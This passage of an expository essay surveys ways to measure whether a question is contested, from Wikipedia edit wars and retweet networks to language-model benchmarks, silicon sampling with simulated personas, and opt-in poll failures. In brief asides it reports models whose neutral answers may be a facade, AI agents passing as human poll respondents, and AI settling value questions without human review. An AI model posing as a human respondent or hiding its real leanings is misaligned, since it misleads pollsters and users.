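5. Take the walks that ended on side X and work out what share began on X (Pxx) and what share began on Y (Pyx). Do the same for the walks that ended on Y (Pyy and Pxy).

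The random-walk controversy score is then

RWC = Pxx Pyy − Pyx Pxy.

If 90% of the walks that ended on X also began on X, and 80% of those that ended on Y also began on Y, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.70. Since the shares for each side add up to one, the formula reduces to Pxx + Pyy − 1. The score is 1 when no walk crosses over and 0 when the starting side makes no difference.

Garimella and colleagues tried the score on ten hashtags they considered controversial and ten they did not, and it separated the two sets better than the rival measures. The formula does not take into account what the camps disagree about or whether it matters. When they applied it to other researchers' data, retweets about gun control after the Sandy Hook school shooting scored 0.70, and retweets about two Brazilian football clubs scored 0.67. Among hashtags that trended in the summer of 2015, one for National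 Fried Chicken Day, which had set meat-eaters against vegetarians, scored 0.39, and one about the burning of Black churches scored 0.33.

The score can also be high when there are no camps. Partitioning software always returns two groups, and it can find a fairly convincing division even in a random network. Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021), in *Separating Polarization from Noise*, tested eight network scores, including this one, and none was reliably zero for random networks. They also shuffled real networks, keeping each user's number of links but changing whom they linked to. A network about a British election debate scored 0.57 before shuffling and 0.27 after, so about half of the score came from the network's size and how the links were distributed among users. For a Finnish hashtag, #translaw, the score was 0.68 before and 0.74 after. A few users in that network had so many links that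 random walks got stuck near where they started.

Researchers can correct a network's polarisation score by comparing the network with shuffled copies of itself. On 203 Twitter networks that people had labelled as polarised or not, this correction improved the scores' performance by 38% to 220%, and it mattered more than the choice of score. An uncorrected score of 0.68 is therefore weak evidence that a network is polarised.

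Even a corrected score measures links between users rather than their opinions. *Reducing Controversy by Connecting Opposing Views* (2016) presents a method for choosing which new links would lower the random-walk score most. A user can create such a link by retweeting an opponent without either of them changing their opinion.

### Learning from the surrounding words

Text was at first the least promising evidence of controversy. Garimella and colleagues could not separate controversial from uncontroversial hashtags by the words people used, although the emotional tone of the posts varied more on the controversial ones. Ortiz de Zarate and Feuerstein (2020), in *Vocabulary-based Method for Quantifying Controversy in Social Media*, had more success by using retweets to identify the camps and then training a classifier to recognise each camp's vocabulary.

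Sznajder and colleagues estimated whether a concept is controversial using only the words around it. They took Wikipedia sentences that linked to the concept's article and hid the concept's name. Their simplest method starts from even odds and adjusts them for each remaining word. Suppose "rights" is four times as common around controversial concepts as around others, and "annual" is half as common. If a sentence contains both and no other informative words, the odds that its concept is controversial are 4 × 0.5 = 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. The concept's score is the average over its sentences. These scores correlated at 0.65 with crowdworkers' ratings, compared with 0.59 for BERT, an early language model.

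The most informative words included "people", "issues" and "rights", but also "sexual" and "religious". This suggests that the software had partly learned which subjects are controversial instead of the language that signals controversy. When the researchers held back a whole category, such as religion, from training, accuracy on their larger set fell from 0.86 to 0.78.

A classifier needs thousands of labelled pages, and nobody had labelled that many by hand. In *Improved and Robust Controversy Detection in General Web Pages Using Semantic Approaches*, Linmans, van de Velde and Kanoulas (2018) used weak labels, which are easy to produce and should be right more often than not. They started from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, followed links from those articles for up to two steps, and labelled every page they reached as controversial. They used random articles as the non-controversial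 class. This gave them 23,703 pages for training. The labels contain obvious errors, since an article on abortion may well link to an innocuous page about ultrasound. According to Sznajder and colleagues, Wikipedia's editors also draw up the list on the basis of edit wars, so a classifier trained on these labels is partly detecting edit wars indirectly.

Linmans and colleagues then made the test harder in three ways. They trained on pages from 2009 and tested on pages from 2018, they held back whole topics, and they trained on Wikipedia and tested on other websites. The figures are F1 scores, on which 1 is perfect:

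| Classifier | Same year | Trained on 2009 | Unseen topic | Outside Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Word probabilities | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Neural network, short phrases | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Neural network, words within sentences | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The weighted word counts identified 69% of the controversial pages when the training data came from the same year, but 19% when it was nine years old, presumably because they depended on the names of the controversies of 2009. The neural networks' performance fell less because they represent words by meaning, so a new term can resemble an old one. But even the best of them did considerably worse with older training data. The test pages were also weakly labelled, so these figures measure agreement with Wikipedia's list and its links more than with anyone's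 considered judgment.

Researchers have defined controversy in text in incompatible ways. In *Linguistic Characterization of Divisive Topics Online*, Beel, Xiang and colleagues (2021) point out that people can discuss a divisive topic calmly. They collected Reddit conversations about abortion, climate change and gun control, and called a conversation contentious if readers' votes on it were unusually mixed. Another common definition, based on the ratio of positive to negative language, picked out different conversations, and good models could not predict that ratio better than chance. In *ControversialQA*, Wang, Zhu and Yang also defined controversy by votes and found no strong correlation between it and sentiment, so angry language is evidently a poor measure of how many people disagree.

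Language models have replaced most of this work on text. For a few years they were used as components of other systems. Benslimane, Azé and colleagues (2021), in *Controversy Detection*, used BERT to turn Reddit users' posts into numbers and fed these into a classifier together with the network of replies. A chatbot doesn't need weak labels or a training set of controversial pages, and unlike any of the older methods, it can assess a question that has no article or hashtag. Language models have not replaced edit histories and retweets, which record what people did as recently as last week. A model without access to them has only the text it learned from.

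### Asking a language model

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DEBATEQA*, tested how well chatbots recognise a debate. They assembled 2,941 debatable questions, such as whether birth order influences personality, and put 1,000 of them to 12 models without any hint that people disagree. Another language model then read each question and reply, and scored the reply 1 if it acknowledged that the question was debatable and 0 if not. The average is the model's Dispute Awareness. The researchers used two different judges:

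| Model | Phi-3 medium as judge | Qwen2 1.5B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.8% | 96.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.4% | 94.7% |
| Phi-3 small | 89.9% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 89.5% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 86.4% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 79.2% | 83.6% |
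| Phi-3 mini | 71.6% | 79.4% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognising debate. However, they tested models from 2024 or earlier, and Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models are more decisive about moral dilemmas, so the scores may no longer hold. Small differences in the table mean little, because the judges matched human labels on at most about 80% of replies. The scores also depend strongly on instructions. On a sample of 200 questions, a prompt that told the models the questions were debatable and asked for detail raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 86.5% to 98%, and Phi-3 mini's from 76.5% to 96%. Because the scores rose when the prompt gave the models the answer, they at least partly measure style.

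A more serious problem is that every question in the set is meant to be debatable, so a program that replied "people disagree about this" to everything would score 100% and beat GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues warn that developers could use the measure to build models that present settled facts as open debates.

Including settled questions in the test would expose a program that labels every question "debatable". If half the questions were contested and half settled, that program would be right 50% of the time. A detector that flagged 90% of the contested questions and 10% of the settled ones would miss some contested questions but be right 90% of the time overall. In use, though, most of the questions this detector flagged might be settled. If 50 of every 1,000 questions from users were contested, it would flag 45 of those and 95 of the other 950, so about two-thirds of the flagged questions would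 be settled.

The No-Consensus benchmark has the same gap. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, gathered about 900 items on which they expected people to disagree, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and unsolved scientific questions. They gave five models different jobs. A model might answer a question itself, with "debatable" among the options. Or it might act as a judge, which meant comparing two essays for opposite answers, scoring each essay separately, or picking the winner of a debate between two copies of a model. On 100 topics from the debating website ProCon, these were the shares of neutral verdicts, counting ties and equal scores as neutral:

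| Model | Answering | Comparing essays | Scoring essays separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | under 1% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | under 1% | 26% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13% | 30% | 38% |

Radharapu and colleagues infer that the neutrality of direct answers may be a facade. But a judge who prefers the better of two essays on gun control may still think the question is open, and the researchers noticed that judges paid more attention to the quality of the reasoning than to the side taken.

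Their preliminary test with GPT-4o is more worrying for anyone who wants to detect controversy automatically. When they left "debatable" off the list of options, the model often picked a side, as many poll respondents do when they aren't offered "don't know". Asking a model "Is this contested?" already offers that option, so it may give a developer very different results from observing how the model answers when nobody mentions it.

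The benchmark also cannot show whether the most neutral model is the best at telling open questions from settled ones, because it includes no settled questions. Mistral 7B, a small model, gave neutral answers to 99% of the ProCon topics, 99% of the questions of taste and all of the unsolved scientific questions, but it may answer settled questions neutrally too.

### How a question gets onto the list

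Before a benchmark can test whether a model identifies controversial questions, someone has to decide which questions are controversial. Most of the questions Xu and colleagues reused came from *DELPHI*, for which Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues had people label questions from the website Quora. Others came from ConflictingQA, a set of questions on which web pages give conflicting evidence. *VAL-Bench* takes its items from the controversy sections of Wikipedia articles. All of these sources contain traces of existing arguments, though a controversy section may describe a scandal in which nobody defends the culprit.

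Radharapu and colleagues selected questions by how people had divided on them when they had that data. For the moral dilemmas, 25 people had answered each question, and the researchers kept a question if its most popular answer got no more than 70%. With so few respondents, about one in nine questions that divide the public 80 to 20 would also pass. Six of the ten datasets had no such answers, so the researchers chose those questions by type.

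The results oddly include some factual questions. No-Consensus includes the question of whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, and DebateQA includes the question of how crop circles form, with extraterrestrials listed as one perspective. People disagree about both, so they count as contested on the behavioural criterion, but a model that treated every answer as equally respectable would mislead its users. Radharapu and colleagues concede that people may disagree about whether the Adam and Eve question belongs on the list.

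IssueBench separates near-consensus issues from contested ones, which is closer to what a test of detection needs. MoralChoice could serve the same purpose, since it has both clear-cut and ambiguous scenarios. A good control should also be a question that a detector could easily mislabel as contested. OpenAI's example of whether tall people may play sports would catch only a very crude detector, whereas a question about vaccine safety would catch one that mistakes loud public argument for real doubt.

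### Loud questions and divided questions

The edit-war and network scores measure attention and conflict in one place over one period. Football is highly controversial in the Spanish Wikipedia but not in the other editions that Yasseri and colleagues examined. Garimella and colleagues scored Venezuelan political tweets day by day and found that the controversy score dropped on the day President Hugo Chávez died in 2013, as people on all sides and abroad shared the news. It then rose as the parties turned to the next election. Venezuelans are unlikely to have agreed about politics that day, and contention, the chance that two randomly chosen people hold conflicting views, could have stayed the same throughout.

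The difference between attention and division is clearest when people argue furiously about a settled question. Sznajder and colleagues give global warming as an example of a concept most people would call controversial, and Beel and colleagues chose climate change as one of their three divisive topics. Both are correct about how people behave. But these methods score whole topics, and a high score for climate change is no reason to escalate the factual question of whether humans are causing it.

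A settled value question can score high too. Suppose two apologists for slavery, with 150 and 120 edits to the article on it, have each traded reverts with the same four editors, who have made 200, 90, 80 and 60. After the pair with the highest value is excluded, the remaining values add up to 580, and M = 6 × 580 = 3,480. If nobody banned the two in time, their persistence would be enough to rank the article among the 12,000 most disputed in the English edition.

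Automatic detection can miss a question that would divide people if they considered it, but that nobody is discussing. For example, there is probably no edit war or hashtag about whether a criminal record should count in allocating a kidney. An edit-war score of zero would put this question alongside the article on pumpkins, which Yasseri and colleagues use as an example of peaceful editing.

A language model can consider the kidney question because it doesn't need a record of past disputes, but it may not recognise that the question is contested. The No-Consensus set includes 43 moral dilemmas that, like the kidney question, have drawn little public argument. In one, doctors could save four patients from paraplegia by a procedure that would inflict it on a fifth. People had disagreed about these dilemmas, but all five models gave neutral answers less often than on the well-known topics from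 ProCon. The share of neutral answers fell from 90% to 40% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 94% to 47% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 94% to 84% for GPT-4o.

One explanation is that models identify a contested question partly by its fame, because their training data includes so many articles that call abortion or gun control controversial. Another is that a detailed story gives a model more information to base a verdict on than a one-line policy question does. Forty-three dilemmas are too few to decide between these explanations. A better test would need several hundred questions that divide people in a poll but have never caused an argument online, some written as stories and some as single sentences.

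## Public opinion simulated by language models

A developer who doesn't trust a language model to judge whether a question is contested can instead have the model answer the question thousands of times, each time in the role of a different imaginary person, and count the answers as though they came from a poll. Such a set of answers is called a silicon sample.

The method is fast and cheap. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) produced 60,360 sets of survey answers from simulated Singaporeans for about $300 in fees. Silicon samples can also be generated for questions that no pollster has asked and nobody has argued about online. Within an afternoon, a developer could have figures on whether a criminal record should count in allocating a kidney. It is hard to know whether real people would have answered the same way.

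### From persona to percentage

Researchers usually build a silicon sample like this:

1. Choose a population and find out who belongs to it. Most researchers borrow the respondents of an existing survey, with their ages, incomes, religions and so on.
2. Turn each respondent's characteristics into a persona, a short description such as "You are a 46-year-old married nurse. You are a Muslim."
3. Add the question and its answer options, and instruct the model to answer as that person.
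4. Repeat this for every persona, often many times each, because real people with the same characteristics disagree.
5. Add up the answers, giving each type of person the weight that type has in the population.

In symbols, the simulated share giving an answer is

Σ (share of the population that is of type t) × (share of type t's simulated answers that give it),

summed over all types. Suppose 40% of a population is young and 60% is old, and that 30% of the young personas and 60% of the old ones say a criminal record should count. The simulated share is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 48%.

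Weighting the personas by real population shares keeps the model from over-representing some types of respondent and under-representing others, as it would if it invented its own. Errors in the answers would remain. For example, if the old personas say yes too often, they will still do so when their share of the sample is correct.

### The first tests

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The personas came from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. Simulated and real votes in presidential elections correlated at 0.90 to 0.94, a high correlation for a model not built for this purpose. The match was poor for voters who leaned toward neither party.

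That exception matters more for measuring contestedness than the headline figure does. A persona that includes a person's party is nearly enough to predict her vote, unless she is an independent. Most value questions are like predicting an independent's vote, because the persona doesn't contain the answer. An ordinary persona doesn't include a person's views on kidneys, for example.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 the characteristics of 7,530 respondents to the same survey, including their party and ideology, and had it simulate each respondent 30 times. The simulated respondents rated from 0 to 100 how warmly they felt toward 11 groups, such as Muslims or the Republican Party. Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the real one, but the simulated answers varied less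 than the real ones, especially about racial and religious groups. A researcher using them to plan a study of hostility between the parties would have calculated that 16 participants were enough, when 129 were needed based on the real data.

The results also depended on details unrelated to public opinion. Leaving politics out of the persona made the errors much larger for the parties, gay people and Muslims. The same prompt gave noticeably different scores in April and July 2023 because OpenAI had updated the model in between. A question measured with a silicon sample could therefore move from "contested" to "settled" without any change in public opinion.

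### Why simulated people agree too much

Newer models still produce too little disagreement. Lam and colleagues used GPT-5.4, with weights from March 2026, to simulate 2,012 Singaporeans who had taken part in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The 27 questions covered the effects of immigration and whether practices such as tax evasion and euthanasia are ever justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The simulated averages were moderately close, missing the real ones by about 0.4 standard deviations. The simulated answers kept only about 24% of the real spread. These are some of the moral questions, with the model answering a few questions at a time:

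| Practice | Real standard deviation | Simulated standard deviation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 2.99 | 2.08 | 70% |
| Abortion | 2.70 | 1.09 | 40% |
| Euthanasia | 3.17 | 1.18 | 37% |
| Death penalty | 2.99 | 0.64 | 21% |
| Benefits fraud | 2.20 | 0.00 | 0% |

The simulation did best by far on homosexuality. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model recognised it as the one moral issue actively disputed in Singapore. But real Singaporeans' answers varied just as much on the death penalty, and more on euthanasia. A developer relying on the simulation would have sent homosexuality to human review but might have let an AI settle the death penalty, because nearly all the simulated Singaporeans answered that question near the middle of the scale. This fits the suspicion that models recognise contested questions partly by their fame, although Singapore's use of the death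 penalty is also well known.

On some questions, the simulation showed almost no disagreement. One question asked whether immigration fills important job vacancies. Judging from the average and spread of the real responses, about 53% of people agreed, 29% disagreed and 18% found it hard to say, which gives a contention of 0.30. Practically every simulated respondent agreed, so simulated contention was zero. This question is mostly factual, but nothing suggests that the model would do better on a similar one about values.

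Some of the disagreement missing from the simulation may just be random answers in the poll. Real respondents gave terrorism an average of 1.29, and the simulated ones all answered 1. If everybody thought terrorism was never justifiable but 6% of respondents answered at random, the real average would be about 1.29. In that case, the simulation may be closer to considered opinion than the poll is. This explanation doesn't work for benefits fraud, where a third of respondents would have had to answer at random to produce the real average of 2.51.

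Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a likely cause. In a silicon sample, if 70% of people like a given persona would say yes, the model should say yes in about 70% of its replies as that persona. But when the researchers told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. They also put real survey questions to the same persona 50 times each, and in 57% of cases all 50 answers were the same.

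Training a raw language model to be an instruction-following assistant makes it worse at matching the requested shares. In all three model families the researchers could compare, the assistant version was further from those shares than the raw version, though the raw versions were not reliable either. In a fourth family, the error grew with every stage of assistant training.

A language model can estimate the distribution of public opinion more accurately when asked for it directly than when it simulates individual respondents. Jang, Kim and Lee compared the two methods on 100 questions from the Pew Research Center. In one, they added up the answers of 100 personas. In the other, they asked the model, in a single call without personas, what share of the public would choose each option. They measured error as the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the real distribution.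 The error was 0.46 with personas and 0.22 with the direct question. Varying the order of the options and the phrasing of the question between personas reduced their error to 0.36.

An error of 0.22 is still large for a developer deciding whether to escalate. On a second set of questions with only two to four options, three open models' descriptions were off by 0.18 to 0.20. For a yes-or-no question, an error of 0.2 could make a public divided 80 to 20 appear divided 60 to 40, or unanimous. Software that predicts disagreement directly may also understate extreme disagreement. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), models that predicted how far raters would take opposite sides gave scores of about 0.4 to items whose true score was close to 1, partly because the training data contained few such items.

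### When every member of a group gives the same answer

Demographic characteristics predict opinions only weakly. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) used five of them to predict people's real answers within each of 30 European countries. The typical correlation was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. Nearly all the disagreement within a country is therefore between people whom a standard persona would describe in much the same way. A silicon sample can reproduce that disagreement only by giving different answers for the same persona, which the models in Jang, Kim and Lee's tests could hardly do.

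The effect depends on how real disagreement is distributed within and between parties. Suppose two parties of equal size each favour compulsory vaccination by 60 to 40, and every persona gives its own party's most common answer. The simulation shows unanimous support, and contention falls from 0.48 to zero. If instead 80% of one party and 40% of the other are in favour, the simulation shows one party entirely in favour and the other entirely against. Overall contention barely changes, from 0.48 to 0.50, but the simulation hides the many dissenters within each party.

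Bisbee and colleagues found a milder version of this in ChatGPT's answers. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme. The differences were often 10 to 20 points on the 100-point scale. So a silicon sample can understate how much people disagree and overstate how hostile their groups are. In the second vaccination example, a score that multiplies support across groups, as Polis's does, would fall from 0.32 to zero.

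Wang's study shows that a model may use little of the persona it is given. It covered 42 questions from the European Social Survey and two small open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each question, Wang correlated the simulated national averages with the real ones. When the persona gave only gender, age and birth year, the typical correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the name alone did just as well. Adding details about work, income or politics did not consistently improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

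Within countries, the simulated answers barely correlated with those of the people they were supposed to represent, typically at 0.03 or less. The better model's answers had about 60% of the real spread, but when Wang repeated a run, 95% of the variation within countries turned out to be random.

The models' knowledge of countries was not especially good either. Wang also predicted each country's averages from those of its neighbours, without a language model, and got closer to the real figures than the models did on 41 of the 42 questions. On some questions the models ranked the countries backward. The worst was whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, where the correlation was −0.82. The prompt had given the answer scale only in numbers, and on that question low numbers meant agreement. Naming the ends of the scale in words largely removed such reversals. Larger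 models might avoid this mistake, but a developer without poll results for comparison would not have noticed it.

Models predict people's answers better when they have better information about them. Wang cites research in which models given long interviews or survey answers from real people predicted their other answers 82% to 86% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. But a developer who interviews a thousand people to get this information could ask them about kidneys directly in the same interviews.

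### Right percentages, wrong people

A silicon sample can match the percentages on every question and still misrepresent how people combine their views. Suppose a public splits evenly on legal abortion and on the death penalty, and all four combinations of views are equally common. If half of the simulated personas support legal abortion and oppose the death penalty, and the other half hold the opposite views, both questions still split 50 to 50. But the simulation omits the people who oppose both abortion and the death penalty, in line with Catholic teaching, and the people who accept both.

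Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, proposed a measure of this failure, the respondent coverage gap. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as one profile, and measured the distance between two profiles as the average difference between their answers. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each real respondent, find the distance to the most similar simulated respondent. Take the 95th percentile of these distances, which only the worst-represented 5% of people exceed.
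2. Do the same with the distance from each real respondent to the most similar other real respondent.
3. Divide the result of step 1 by the result of step 2.

If step 1 gives 0.38 and step 2 gives 0.30, the gap is 0.38 / 0.30, or 1.27. A gap of 1 means the simulated respondents resemble the real ones as closely as a second sample of real people would. Kumagae and Kaneko checked this with a second sample of real people and got 1.00.

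One study tested six models on American respondents to the World Values Survey and the 2024 election survey. Each comparison matched 100 real people who shared certain characteristics, such as being women in their thirties, with 100 simulated people who had the same characteristics. The study also generated artificial respondents with two statistical methods. The first drew each answer independently from the real distribution of answers to that question, so a respondent's view on abortion had no connection with her view on religion. The second, a Gaussian copula, also matched the correlation between the real answers to each pair of questions.

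| Artificial respondents | World Values Survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, with each question's shares corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six models did worse than drawing each answer independently, a method that produces simulated people whose opinions on different questions are unrelated. The comparison somewhat favors the two statistical methods, because both used answers from the same people they were meant to reproduce. A developer without a poll could use neither. Still, the models were given a persona and up to three of the respondent's earlier answers, and had presumably been trained on a great deal of text about Americans.

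Correcting each question's shares to match the real ones removed between a third and a half of the models' excess over 1 on the World Values Survey. The rest came from combining answers incorrectly. Going from 100 to 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones removed just over half of the excess for three open models, lowering their scores from between 1.20 and 1.27 to between 1.09 and 1.13. Independently drawn answers reached 1.00 with the same 10,000. Giving the models a respondent's full history of answers reduced the gap in every case, and in two of twelve cases brought it clearly below that of independent answers. None of the settings that Kumagae and Kaneko tried beat the copula. Both surveys were American, so the gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

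Three of the models, including Llama 3.3 70B, simulated people who clustered around typical profiles, so unusual respondents had no counterpart. On the election survey, the other three produced combinations of answers that resembled no real respondent's. Someone looking for dissenters would miss real ones with the first group of models and find invented ones with the second.

Contention on a single question depends only on that question's percentages, so a large coverage gap does not by itself make the score wrong. The gap matters when a developer wants to know why people disagree. Opponents of compulsory vaccination may distrust the vaccine or object to compulsion, and the obvious way to tell them apart is to look at their other answers. Those who also oppose seat-belt laws probably object to compulsion. If the simulation combines answers in ways real respondents do not, the developer may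 get the right amount of opposition but mistake a difference in values for a factual error, and may consult the wrong people.

### Who gets the kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models from 2024 and 2025 on cases from earlier experiments in which people chose which of two patients should receive a single kidney. In cases where one patient was better placed in every respect, more than 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models.

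In other cases, the considerations conflicted and people were persistently divided. Most models often favoured the patient whom the majority had not chosen. The models often treated the number of serious crimes a patient had committed as decisive, whereas people were willing to weigh it against whether the patient had children to support or how much the patient drank.

The models' choices also showed much less disagreement than people's. Across 14 simpler cases about age, drinking and dependants, 17.3% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the models' choices. A single question with those splits would have a contention of 0.29 among people and at most 0.12 in a model's repeated answers.

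The models missed people's indecision as well as their disagreement. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people chose it fairly often in nearly all the cases, while the models very rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku came closest but remained well below the human rate. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. A person who would rather flip a coin takes neither side but is indicating that the choice is hard, which is a reason for human review. A count of yes and no answers leaves this out, and a simulation would be even less likely to show it.

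Training on human choices helped only partly. The researchers trained four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each. The best model's accuracy rose from 45% to 66% when coin flips were allowed. Before training, the models never flipped a coin. Afterward they did so quite often, but more than 60% of their flips were on decisions where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the decisions where the person had flipped. A developer who checked only the overall rate of indecision could easily have thought the problem was solved.

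Dickerson and colleagues asked each model the same questions repeatedly without giving it personas, so the responses were not silicon samples in the strict sense. Personas might have produced more varied answers. But the participants had mostly lived in Western, prosperous countries, whose populations models usually simulate best, so the comparison was not unusually hard.

### From polled questions to new ones

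Developers most need simulation for questions with no polls, where they can't check the result. The usual defence is that the model's answers match the polls where polls exist, so they will probably be about right on a new question too. *Out of One, Many* contains a careful version of this argument, in which researchers first show that a model accurately reflects human opinion on a particular topic, and only then use it to study that topic before, or instead of, collecting human data.

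*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an impressive result in favor of simulation: GPT-4 predicted the effects of 70 survey experiments, with a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real effects. Each effect is a difference between the average answers of two groups, so a simulation could predict it perfectly even if it gave every member of a group the same answer. How contested a question is depends on how answers spread around the average, so success at predicting these effects is little evidence that a developer could use a model to measure contention.

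The argument also holds only if the new question resembles the old ones in whatever makes a simulation accurate, and nobody knows what that is. In Singapore, homosexuality and the death penalty appeared in the same list of questions, with the same scale and respondents, so a developer who had validated the model on homosexuality would have had good reason to trust it on the death penalty. In Wang's study, correlations for questions from a single survey ran from +0.82 to −0.82. Sharing a topic, or even a questionnaire, with validated questions is evidently not enough to ensure that a new question will be simulated accurately.

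Ku and colleagues gave three open language models a respondent's answers to 28 questions from a 2024 survey of Taiwanese voters and had them predict that person's answers to 14 others from the same survey. The best model was exactly right 52% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 47% of the time, and a random forest, a conventional statistical method, was right 58% of the time after being trained on other respondents' answers.

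Accuracy varied widely by subject, averaging 67% on which party would best improve welfare and 23% on whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification with China, the central division in Taiwanese politics. The second question had eleven answer options, which made an exact match harder, but the random forest reached 56% with the same options. The models were therefore least accurate on a question that any method for detecting contested questions should identify.

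Even these results probably overstate how well the method works. The prompts told the models how the population as a whole had answered, to give them a realistic starting point, but a developer with an unpolled question is still trying to find that out. Having this information may be why these models kept 67% to 85% of the real spread, far more than GPT-5.4 did in Singapore.

Another reason for caution is that polled questions are not a random selection. Pollsters mostly ask about matters the public is already arguing over, and they publish the results, which may end up in a model's training data. If a model's answers match an old poll, the match could reflect knowledge of people, knowledge of the poll, or a stereotype that happens to be accurate, and Wang points out that the match alone doesn't show which.

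A developer could repair the argument by choosing the test questions at random. For example, they could randomly draw 100 value questions that users have asked a chatbot, poll the public on all of them, and compare the results with the simulation. The poll would need safeguards because AI agents can now pass as human respondents. If the simulation put 10 of the 100 questions on the wrong side of the escalation threshold, its error rate on all such questions would be about 10%, give or take 6 points. That would be a good reason to trust the simulation on average, but the developer still wouldn't know which unpolled questions it got wrong, and they would have to repeat the test after replacing the model.

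### The model's beliefs about people

A silicon sample summarizes what a model's training has led it to produce when a prompt mentions certain kinds of people, although it looks like data about the public. A poll of 60,360 people would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. For a silicon sample of that size, the same formula measures only how much the model's answers would vary if someone ran it again. Adding personas reduces this variation but doesn't bring the result closer to what the public thinks.

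This objection is not fatal, because human experts also estimate public opinion from their beliefs about people. The annotators of Social Chemistry 101 did much the same when they guessed how many others would agree with a rule. Such beliefs can be accurate, and anyone can test them by asking the people concerned. Jang, Kim and Lee found that asking the model directly for its estimate was more accurate than having it simulate the votes of a hundred personas, which suggests that it is better to present the result openly as the model's estimate.

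The worry is more serious for people who have written less than others have written about them. Wang cites research in which models given a group identity reproduced outsiders' portrayals of the group instead of what its members say. A model trained on what white Americans published in 1850 would have had to simulate enslaved people largely from their owners' descriptions. Even with perfect population weights, it might still have simulated many enslaved people as content.

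When a simulation is used to decide which questions go to human reviewers, wrongly showing agreement is more dangerous than wrongly showing disagreement, because the mistake is less likely to be caught. Reviewers who receive a question that was wrongly marked as divisive may notice that nobody disagrees. If the simulation wrongly shows agreement, the AI settles the question without anyone asking the public, and the mistake remains. The same model may also be giving the answer, with the same misconceptions about who would object. Simulations err mostly toward too much agreement. A developer could reasonably treat simulated disagreement as a reason to run a real poll, but simulated agreement is very weak evidence that an AI may go ahead alone.

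## Fringe dissent and small minorities

Suppose a developer polls the public on three value questions, and each time 3% of respondents disagree with the rest. On the first question, the 3% were joking or clicked the wrong box, so nobody really disagrees. On the second, they sincerely think that slavery was not wrong. This is a fringe view, because very few people hold it and their arguments for it would not survive scrutiny. On the third, they belong to a religious community whose burial customs a proposed law would forbid. Contention is 0.06 in all three cases. An AI that ignored the 3% every time would be right in the first two cases but would treat the religious community unjustly in the third.

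### The Holocaust poll

In December 2023 *The Economist* and the polling firm YouGov reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". The finding made international news. Historical evidence settles this factual question, but pollsters use the same methods for value questions, and the same problem can occur there.

YouGov had used an opt-in panel, whose members sign up to take surveys and earn points they can exchange for gift cards. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes an attempt to repeat the result. In January 2024, Pew asked 5,140 adults the question in the same words, using a panel it recruits by post from randomly chosen home addresses. Only 3% of those under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group.

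The two polls also differed on abortion. In the opt-in poll, 48% of young adults said it should always be illegal or be legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's. Three other random-sample surveys from 2023, which worded the question differently, found that 26% to 28% of young adults opposed legal abortion, so the opt-in figure was probably wrong.

Pew already suspected that many opt-in respondents were not answering sincerely. In a 2022 experiment, it had asked them whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Almost no American is, but 12% of those who said they were under 30 and 24% of those who said they were Hispanic answered yes. Some may have misreported their age or ethnicity too, since claiming to be young or Hispanic can help a respondent get past the screening questions and earn the reward.

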